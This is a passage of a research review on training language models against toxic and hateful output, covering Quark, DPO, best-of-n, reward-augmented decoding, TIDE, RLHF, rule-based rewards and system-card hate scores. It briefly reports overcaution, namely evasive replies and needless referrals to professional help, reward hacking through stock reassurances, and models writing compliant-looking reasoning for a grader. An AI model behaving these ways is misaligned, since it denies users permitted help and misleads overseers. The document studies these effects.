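These experiments differ from current practice in the length of the texts and in how often the model produces toxic ones. The texts were short, at most 48 tokens in the studies of reward placement. A modern chatbot's answer can run to many hundreds, and a single score at the end then gives much less information about which words were at fault. Denser rewards should matter more for such answers, though none of these studies tested this. However, a well-behaved model rarely produces toxic text for the classifier to penalize. If one reply in 10,000 is toxic, only about one in 600 batches of 16 replies contains a toxic one, and the model learns nothing about toxicity from the rest. Training a current model this way would depend heavily on finding prompts that still provoke toxic replies, as Villate-Castillo and colleagues had to do even for a chatbot with 90 million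 parameters.

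## Can the same reward be used without reinforcement learning?

Developers can also use a toxicity score without PPO. They can sort a model's own samples by score and train on them as ordinary text, build pairs of toxic and harmless texts for DPO, or leave the model unchanged and apply the score as it generates text. In tests so far, mostly on GPT-2, these methods reduce toxicity about as much as PPO does. They differ more in how much computation they need, how much access to the model they require, and how much harm a wrong score can cause.

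### Quark: training on sorted samples

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced PPO's update with ordinary language-model training, except that a marker in front of each example tells the model how good the example is. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, Perspective scores the results, and they join a growing pool.
2. A program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own marker, an extra token added to the vocabulary.
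3. The model trains on samples from all five groups, each with its group's marker in front of the prompt.

After the first round, the model writes new samples with the top group's marker in front. These tend to be less toxic than the old ones, so the standard for the top group rises. The finished model gets the top marker with every prompt. Insults stay in the training data, but the model learns to associate them with the bottom marker.

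The training objective is

maximise the average of log π( y | x, marker ) − β · Σ KL( π₀ ‖ π )

The first term is ordinary language modelling, and the sum runs over the tokens of y. At each token, the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas PPO usually estimates the divergence from the one token it sampled. Lu and colleagues class Quark as reinforcement learning because the model learns from scores on its own samples, although it doesn't use advantage estimates, clipping or a value network.

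They trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic ones, with 25 continuations per prompt. They also tested it on story-writing prompts it had not seen in training.

| Test and model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealToxicityPrompts: unchanged | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
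| RealToxicityPrompts: PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| Story prompts: unchanged | 0.572 | 61.0% | 12.99 | 0.82 |
| Story prompts: PPO | 0.234 | 4.8% | 15.49 | 0.81 |
| Story prompts: Quark | 0.193 | 1.8% | 14.49 | 0.82 |

Quark scores better than PPO on toxicity and fluency in both tests, with about equal diversity, but the evidence for its better fluency is stronger than the evidence for its lower toxicity. Its lead on RealToxicityPrompts is small, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the training often enough to give margins of error. The appendix of *Quark* (2022) also reports a human evaluation using 100 prompts from each test, with three raters per comparison. On RealToxicityPrompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. They found Quark's text more fluent in 28%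 and PPO's in 18%. On the story prompts, they found Quark's text less toxic in 15% and PPO's in 8%.

Training only on the top group lowered the toxicity probability further, to 1.4%, compared with 3.5% for all five groups on the same validation prompts. But diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of least toxic samples.

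Removing the KL penalty ruined the text in several PPO experiments but made little difference with Quark, where perplexity rose only to 13.3. This is probably because Quark trains the model to imitate samples, and within any one round the model gains nothing by going beyond them, while PPO keeps updating the model as long as the score rises.

As a side effect, the finished model still produces more toxic text when given the bottom marker. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the markers for the toxic groups before releasing a model.

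### Making pairs for DPO

With DPO, most of the work is in making the pairs. People can write a harmless version of each toxic sentence, but this is slow and expensive. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had chat models make their own pairs instead:

1. The model continues 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them implicitly hateful. It then picks out the expressions in its own output that it considers toxic, and the 50 most frequent words form a "signal list".
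2. The model continues more prompts. Whenever it writes a word from the list, it has to answer yes or no to whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text without the offence and continues from there. The toxic version becomes the loser of a pair and the rewrite becomes the winner.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The signal list saves computation because the model does not have to check its text after every word, but the list is a crude filter. Qwen2.5's five most frequent signals include "not", because the method records every word of a flagged phrase such as "are not capable of being civilized".

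Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 ToxiGen prompts, which gave about 6,000 pairs for Qwen2.5 and 19,000 for Llama 3.1. They tested the models on 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts and counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same models on two existing sets of pairs, the human-written ParaDetox and the ChatGPT-written DetoxLLM.

| Model | Toxic before | After ParaDetox | After DetoxLLM | After its own pairs | Perplexity before → after its own pairs |
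| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 2.77 → 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 2.11 → 4.82 |

The models' own pairs worked best every time, but they had the advantage of coming from the same collection as the test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama on ParaDetox sentences instead, its ToxiGen pairs lowered the toxic share only from 9.2% to 7.3%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the same 6,000 prompts to a rival method, CMD, which uses Perspective to help find toxic passages and a separate language model to rewrite them. CMD lowered the toxic share from 26.8% to 14.4%, and the self-made pairs lowered it to 11.4%. A model's own judgment can therefore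 replace an outside classifier, at least for making the pairs.

The effect on text quality is less clear. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, stayed the same or rose slightly. Perplexity more than doubled for two models, but Zhang and colleagues consider this harmless because it stayed below 5. They may be right, since the original model's perplexity of 1.85 is low enough to suggest that it was mostly repeating itself or the prompt. They do not report a measure of diversity, which would have settled the question.

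DPO may reduce the diversity of a model's output. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) report an average maximum toxicity of 0.180 for a DPO-trained GPT-2 large, compared with 0.385 for the original. Diversity also fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and perplexity from 25.6 to 21.6. They interpret this combination as a sign that the model had narrowed to a few safe continuations.

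A toxicity classifier can also select the preference pairs for DPO. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for models that pick up toxicity from earlier text. The model replies once to a toxic conversation and once to a neutral version of it. DPO then treats both as replies to the toxic conversation and prefers the second, so the model learns to reply to a toxic conversation as it would to a neutral one. A pair is kept only if Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rates the rejected reply as more toxic. Without this filter, some pairs would teach differences unrelated to toxicity. DPO changes how likely the toxic reply is, but as *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, it does not erase the internal features behind that reply.

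### Choosing the best of several samples

The simplest way to use a toxicity score is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training of the language model. The model writes n answers, a classifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Suppose each answer is toxic with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the scorer is perfect. The user sees a toxic answer only if all n are toxic. For four answers, the probability that this happens is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

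Real scorers make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested how well several models label ToxiGen texts, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama missed 9.5% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the harmless ones. Suppose a program uses this model as the scorer, picks at random among the answers that pass, and picks any answer if none pass. The probability that a single answer is toxic and passes is 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019, and the probability that it is harmless and passes is 0.8 × 0.953 = 0.762. Therefore, 2.4% of the answers that pass are toxic (0.019 / 0.781).

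| Answers drawn | Toxic result, perfect scorer | Toxic result, imperfect scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |

With four answers, the imperfect scorer lets through 16 times as much toxic text as the perfect one. Drawing more than four hardly helps, because 2.4% of the answers the imperfect scorer passes are toxic, and the toxic share of the output can't fall below that.

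With some scoring errors, sampling more answers makes the result worse. Suppose one answer in 100 is a politely worded slander of a religious group, and the scorer rates it as less toxic than all the others. Best-of-4 would pick such an answer 3.9% of the time, and best-of-25 would pick one 22% of the time.

It also matters whether answers to the same prompt are independent. If one prompt in five always produces a toxic answer and the others never do, the average toxicity rate is still 0.2, but sampling four answers per prompt doesn't lower that rate.

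### Scoring every token

Best-of-n wastes work, because the model finishes answers that went wrong in the first few words. Reward-augmented decoding uses the score earlier. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained the smallest GPT-2 on about two million of Jigsaw's labelled comments to predict a comment's final score from any opening stretch of it. When a larger model writes, the method takes the 20 or 50 most probable next tokens, has the small model score the text with each of them added, and adjusts their probabilities:

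new probability ∝ original probability × exp( β · predicted reward )

This has the same form as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, except that β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a higher β means stronger steering. It only approximates that solution, because it relies on a guess about how the unfinished text will turn out.

For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and predicted rewards of 0.90 and 0.95. With β at 50, the difference in reward multiplies the ratio of the second token's probability to the first's by exp(50 × 0.05), or about 12. The first token's probability falls from 60% to 11%.

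Deng and Raffel tested this on GPT-2 large with 20 candidate tokens:

| Steering | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 | 0.76 |

These figures look better than those of PPO and Quark, but the two sets are not comparable. Unchanged GPT-2 large has a toxicity probability of 25.7% here and 52.0% in the Quark experiments. Its perplexity and diversity are the same in both, so probably the texts are the same and the difference comes from Perspective, which changed in between. Deng and Raffel rescored most of the older methods in 2023 but kept the 2022 figures for PPO and Quark, reasoning that training with the changed scorer would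 have produced a different model. The results suggest that steering can compete with training, but they don't show that it is better.

The method also worked on LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, though less well. With β at 100, the largest model's toxicity probability fell from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suspect the weaker results come from the reward model, which splits text into tokens differently from LLaMA and may therefore misjudge unfinished text.

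The extra computation per token depends on the relative size of the reward model and the language model. By Deng and Raffel's count, scoring 20 candidates multiplies the number of arithmetic operations by 3.4 for GPT-2 large, but by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B. Yidou-Weng and colleagues found a more efficient method for small models, training a simple statistical model to forecast the toxicity of what GPT-2 large would write after each candidate token. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.385 to 0.152 with almost no loss of diversity, and the generation overhead was 14%.

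### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, change these numbers slightly until the model's continuation is no longer toxic. Their method, TIDE, works as follows:

1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation.
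2. A program makes 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings and adds random noise to each. The model continues every copy, and Perspective scores those continuations too.
3. The program combines the noise patterns, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered toxicity, and moves the embeddings in the direction that should lower it.
4. If the new continuation scores below 0.5, the process stops. Otherwise it repeats, up to ten times.

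The estimate of the direction in which toxicity rises is

g = average of [ ( toxicity with noise − toxicity without noise ) / μ ] × noise

where μ sets the size of the noise. If the original continuation scores 0.8 and two noisy copies score 0.6 and 0.9, the embeddings move towards the first copy's noise and away from the second's. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words, so the prompt looks unchanged to a reader.

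Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on 1,199 especially provocative prompts, drawing three continuations of each at a setting close to always choosing the most probable word. For GPT-2 large, TIDE reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 63.9% to 0.3%, while reward-augmented decoding reduced it to 12.0% with about the same perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 61.7% to 6.0% with TIDE and to 9.8% with reward-augmented decoding.

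The comparison favours TIDE because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective's score is below 0.5, and the test counts Perspective scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the texts with Detoxify, and most of TIDE's lead over reward-augmented decoding disappeared. TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.114 compared with 0.121 for GPT-2 large, and 0.123 compared with 0.127 for Llama. The lead remained large only for Qwen3 4B, at 0.091 compared with 0.237.

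TIDE also needs a lot of computation. On these prompts, Llama took an average of 3.15 rounds of 17 continuations each, or about 54 continuations of 20 tokens per result. This took 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 1 second for reward-augmented decoding. Saglam and Kalogerias did not test the obvious alternative of drawing 54 ordinary samples with more randomness and keeping the best.

### Cost, access and dependence on the classifier

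| Method | Cost before use | Extra cost per answer | Access needed | Role of the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Sampling, scoring and training, usually with a value network | None | Model weights | Scores samples throughout training |
| Quark | Sampling, scoring and training, without a value network | One marker token | Model weights | Scores samples throughout training |
| DPO | Making pairs, then training | None | Model weights | Selects the pairs, unless people or the model itself do so |
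| Best-of-4 | None, given a scorer | Three more answers and four scores | Text output only | Scores every answer |
| Reward-augmented decoding | Training a small reward model | 240% on GPT-2 large, 3% on LLaMA 65B | Next-token probabilities | Scores candidates at every token |
| TIDE | Tuning a few settings | About 54 short continuations on hard prompts for Llama 3.1 8B | Input embeddings | Scores every attempt |

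Training usually makes sense for a company that serves millions of answers, because it only has to train the model once. The computation required can be modest. Zhang and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, so their 20,000 prompts would take about 43 hours at that rate. Someone who uses a model through a text-only service can't change its weights, probabilities or embeddings, so best-of-n is the only option. Saglam and Kalogerias describe TIDE as suitable for black-box models, but it requires a service that accepts embeddings as input, and few do.

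Methods that work at generation time are easier to correct. If a classifier penalises harmless mentions of a religion, the developer can replace it the same day, whereas a trained model keeps the bias until someone retrains it. But these methods need the classifier to remain available. When Perspective closes, a model trained on its scores will work as before, but a system that calls it for every answer will need a new classifier, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with the move.

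Developers can use the same classifier to train a model and to check its finished answers at generation time, but the check then adds less protection than it seems to. Training mainly removes the toxic text that the classifier recognises. Most of the toxic text that remains is text the classifier misses, so the check will miss much of it too.

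## How do the makers of chatbots train against hateful and abusive output?

Companies that make chatbots usually train against hate and harassment together with the other categories in their content policies, such as weapons, self-harm and sexual material. The scorer is now usually a preference model, or a language model given a written policy, rather than a small classifier trained on news-site comments. It also has to reward helpfulness. Current chatbots seldom produce hateful text, even in tests designed to be hard, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how much of that is due to the reward.

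### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, in early 2022. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave the reward model many comparisons to learn from, since nine answers form 36 pairs. The researchers then used PPO to train GPT-3 against that reward model.

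On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

All three results fit what the contractors rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues had told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over harmlessness in the training data. The model learned to follow instructions, including instructions to be civil.

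Anthropic deliberately collected comparisons that included harmful replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers two tasks. In one, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* of the two. The core dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

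The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. For example, if someone asks for insults about a neighbour's religion, the most helpful reply is also the most harmful. Bai and colleagues trained on both sets together, and larger models handled the mixture better.

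Bai and colleagues asked workers to mark the worse of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a really good answer to a hateful message. A model trained on such data to avoid harm can do well by being evasive. They saw models go too far in this direction, recommending professional help in reply to questions that were only slightly sensitive.

### Written principles and rules

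Human comparisons are slow to collect, and they go out of date whenever a company changes its content policy. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the harmlessness comparisons with a language model's judgments, guided by 16 short written principles. Training had two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers provocative prompts, often harmfully. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites gives a model that is already fairly harmless.
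2. That model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A feedback model reads a principle and both answers, and chooses the better one. These choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model, and reinforcement learning does the rest.

The feedback model's choice is a probability. If it assigns log-probabilities of −0.2 to answer A and −1.7 to answer B, then A's share is exp(−0.2) / [ exp(−0.2) + exp(−1.7) ], or 82%, and the reward model trains on 0.82 instead of a label that only marks A as better. The reward therefore reflects the feedback model's uncertainty, much as a toxicity classifier's score can reflect the fraction of raters who objected to a comment.

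Crowd workers rated the resulting model as less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its objections instead of shutting down the conversation. But with too much training, it became preachy and began adding stock reassurances to its answers, telling users they were valued and cared for. This is a mild form of reward hacking. The phrases presumably scored well in some conversations, and the model learned to use them everywhere.

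OpenAI's rule-based rewards deal with manners as well as content. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into short statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgmental about the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

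total reward = preference reward + Σ wᵢ · P( statement i is true )

Mu and colleagues fit the weights wᵢ using a small set of synthetic replies to each prompt, ranked by how well they follow the policy. They choose the weights so that the total reward, including the preference reward, puts the replies in that order. This takes little data because there are few weights, and a change of policy requires new rankings instead of a new round of human labelling.

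Suppose that a user asks for a post calling some ethnic group vermin, and that the weights are +1 for declining, −1 for being judgmental and −3 for disallowed content. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Reply | Preference reward | P(declines) | P(judgmental) | P(disallowed) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the post | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Declines with a lecture | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
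| Declines briefly | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

The preference model alone would score writing the post above refusing, and the lecture slightly above the brief refusal. The rules reverse both rankings. For prompts that the policy allows, a different set of rules penalises refusing.

Mu and colleagues tested rule-based rewards on four policy areas, including hate speech. They used an F1 score that is high only when a model is safe and also rarely refuses requests needlessly. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels. The baseline was safe enough, but it refused too many harmless requests.

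### Policies in the reasoning, and safe completions

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, where they can consult a policy. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do this from memory. They first gave a model the relevant part of the content policy with each prompt and collected its reasoning and answers. A second model, which could also read the policy, filtered out the poor ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining examples, so that the model had to recall the rules.

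Reinforcement learning followed, using a grader that was again given the policy. The grader scored only the final answer shown to the user and did not see the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues hid the reasoning because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks compliant might learn to write such reasoning regardless of how it was going to answer.

All these methods still begin by deciding whether a request is allowed, which is hard when the request is ambiguous. A person who asks for common slurs against Roma people may be a bigot or may be writing a filter for a forum, and a model that can only comply or refuse will respond wrongly to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes refusal training as brittle for such prompts and replaces it with safe completions. The grader now judges whether the output is safe and how helpful it is within that limit.

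Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) set out the reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One grader scores safety from 0 to 1, another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. Helpfulness includes pointing the user to something useful that the model can provide. Here are some made-up scores for replies to a user who wants a joke about immigrant colleagues for an office party:

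| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a demeaning joke | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes a milder joke on the same stereotype | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Declines and offers nothing else | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Declines and offers jokes about office life | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero, which adding them would not guarantee. It also gives a bare refusal a low score. The weakness is in the second row, where the milder joke scores higher than the bare refusal. If a model has not yet produced the fourth kind of reply, training can therefore push it towards borderline content. Whether this happens depends on how heavily the grader penalizes a stereotype that contains no slur.

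OpenAI used this training for GPT-5 and reports better safety and much higher helpfulness, both against an older model and in controlled internal experiments. The clearest gains were on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, such as questions about biology or hacking. In the launch tests of August 2025, gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main models, did significantly better than GPT-4o on illicit advice but significantly worse on threatening hate. OpenAI noted that an earlier model, o4-mini, had done about as badly on threatening hate, with a score of 0.724, and promised improvements. Threatening hate has few legitimate uses, so a method designed for ambiguous requests has less room to help.

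### Qwen3Guard as the reward

Most companies publish little about their graders, but Alibaba's Qwen Team released both a guard model and an account of using it as a reward. A guard model normally checks the messages between a chatbot and its users and blocks any it labels as disallowed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages and dialects. The generative version reads a conversation and outputs a label (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category of harm and, for a chatbot's reply, whether it was a refusal.

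The Qwen Team trained the guard model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 1.19 million examples. Chatbots with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team got unsafe replies from base models, which have had no such training. Several Qwen chat models then voted on the labels, which matched a small human-labelled set with an F1 above 0.9. The team also paired each unsafe prompt with a harmless one of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not react to the shared words.

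To create the "controversial" label, the team trained one set of models to be strict and another to be lenient by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples, then ran both on data that neither set had seen. The team labelled an example controversial when the two sets disagreed. A user of the guard can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, the 4-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, strict mode scores higher, with 90.8 compared with 76.3 for loose mode.

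The headline averages use whichever mode did better on each test, which gives the largest guard 90.0 on English prompts, against 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard. With either mode used throughout, the guard averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard. On replies, which are the text a reward has to score, the 4-billion-parameter guard leads clearly even in strict mode alone, averaging 83.6 against 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard.

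If a guard model's label were the only reward, a chatbot could earn the highest reward by refusing every request. The Qwen Team therefore also rewarded a small Qwen3 chatbot for helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, and penalized it for refusals, which the guard model also detects.

The algorithm was group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Qwen introduced in 2025. It computes advantages as GRPO does but clips a different ratio. GRPO has a separate ratio for every token, while GSPO has one for the whole answer y, adjusted for its length:

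s = [ π( y | x ) / π_old( y | x ) ]^( 1 / number of tokens in y )

If each token in a 100-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 2.7 times as likely, and s, the hundredth root of that ratio, is 1.01. If one token doubles in probability and the rest don't change, s is 1.007. GRPO would clip only that token. GSPO clips either the whole answer or none of it, which suits a reward given for the whole answer.

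As with GRPO, a model trained with GSPO learns almost nothing from a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward, so it helps to drop training prompts that the model already handles the same way every time.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a substantial gain in safety with overall helpfulness preserved. The gain did not come from more refusals. To avoid testing the model with the guard used to train it, the Qwen Team used two other models to judge safety: the much larger Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, which comes from outside the company. WildGuard's results deserve more weight because Qwen3-235B helped label the guard's training data and may share the guard's blind spots.

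The experiment is only indirect evidence about hate speech. The guard's content policy groups hate speech with insults, threats, defamation, extremism and misinformation about ethics in a category called "Unethical Acts". The reward has no separate score for hate, so a model could improve a great deal on weapons or drugs while hardly changing on racial stereotypes.

### Hate and harassment in the system cards of 2026

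A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's cards include a score for hate, which is the share of replies that do not break its policy. Since this year, the score also covers harassment, because the two old categories overlapped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, compares seven models that reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August card for updated versions of two of those models, similarly compares the models behind everyday ChatGPT conversations, run at their lowest reasoning settings.

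| Card | Model | Hate and harassment score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.808 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.927 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.943 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.982 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.000 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.000 |
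| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.000 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.965 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.982 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.965 |

The differences between the top scores mean very little. The August scores take only three values, the ones that zero, one and two failures in 57 conversations would give. If the test is about that size, a score of 0.982 means one failed conversation, and a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 5%. OpenAI found no significant difference on hate between August's GPT-5.6 Sol and the June model it replaced.

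The rise from 0.808 to 1.000 among the reasoning models is too large to dismiss in this way, but the choice of test cases may explain part of it. OpenAI built the test from difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet answering well. Newer models would tend to score higher on such cases even if they failed just as often on others. Scores on gory content, however, fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 Thinking to between 0.585 and 0.708 for the three GPT-5.6 models.

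Failures are much rarer in ordinary use than on the hard test. To estimate their rate before release, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000, or one in roughly 11,600, would break the harassment policy. On the hard test, Sol fails about one time in 56, a rate about 200 times higher. The forecast leaves out hate, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough that quoting one as the other would badly mislead readers. The forecast is also limited because automatic labels are imprecise for rare events and the sample includes only text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data.

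In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the measure "safe completion rate". It reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on every category of hard prompts. On requests that combine images and text, Astra scored slightly lower on hate, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI also plots safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and Astra improved on both. Helpfulness matters here because many legitimate requests contain hateful text, such as a moderator's request to reword an abusive comment. These figures are already becoming dated, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to other GPT-6 models.

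Other companies' figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers many kinds of harmful request. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, the model answered 97.84% of them harmlessly, about 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. That figure averages all the categories, so it doesn't show how the model handled hateful content specifically. The categories had also changed since the previous card, with a new one for illegal drugs and others split or merged. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results comparable to Opus 4.8, with very few refusals of harmless requests. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, gave only percentage changes from an earlier Gemini model, which show whether results improved but not how often the model failed.

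Comparisons over time within one company are hardly more reliable. The GPT-5 card had a separate category for threatening hate, so o4-mini's 0.724 cannot be compared with GPT-5.1's 0.808. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change between cards, and that only scores in the same table are directly comparable. The graders are language models applying the company's own policy. A high score therefore means that one OpenAI model rarely flags another's output, and a stereotype that the policy or the grader misses will not lower the score.

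### Separating the reward from everything else

None of these scores isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI runs the tests without the filters that surround the model in its products, so the scores measure the model itself. (According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, small, fast classifiers choose what to check, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner checks it against a written policy.) But the model differs from its predecessor in many ways. OpenAI filters harmful material out of the training data, and it credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the make-up of that data to the grading during reinforcement learning. A model trained on less abuse, or better at recognising it, could score higher on the hate tests with the same reward as before.

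The Qwen experiment comes closer to an answer because it starts from a finished chatbot and adds only reinforcement learning. The controlled comparisons for rule-based rewards and safe completions also come closer. They support the view that a policy-based reward makes a model safer without making it refuse more, at least in the tests their developers chose. Measuring how such a reward affects hateful output would require training two copies of one model on the same prompts, leaving the hate rules out of one copy's reward, and comparing the copies on hateful requests. Current models fail so rarely that detecting a difference would take thousands of hard prompts.

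## Is toxicity removed from a model or only made less likely?

In most cases, training only makes toxicity less likely. The exact solution to the training objective lowers the probability of an insult but never brings it to zero, and researchers who looked inside models trained with DPO found that the parts that promote insults were still there. A newer method that works on the model's internal states makes toxicity harder to bring back, but not impossible. Almost all of this evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, most of which had no other safety training.

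### Probes and value vectors

A language model keeps a list of numbers, known as the residual stream, for each token it processes. In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the list has 1,024 numbers. Each of the model's 24 layers reads the list and adds to its numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information. To build one for toxicity, researchers run labelled comments through the model, record the numbers, and fit one weight to each, so that the weighted sum is high for toxic comments and low for harmless ones. The weights also define a direction, and moving the list of numbers along it raises the probe's toxicity score for the text.

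Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built such a probe for GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but most comments in such collections are harmless, so labelling every comment harmless would also be correct most of the time.

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses when it writes. Lee and colleagues therefore subtracted the probe's direction from the residual stream while GPT-2 generated text. Average toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245, which shows that the direction affects what the model writes. Perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.6.

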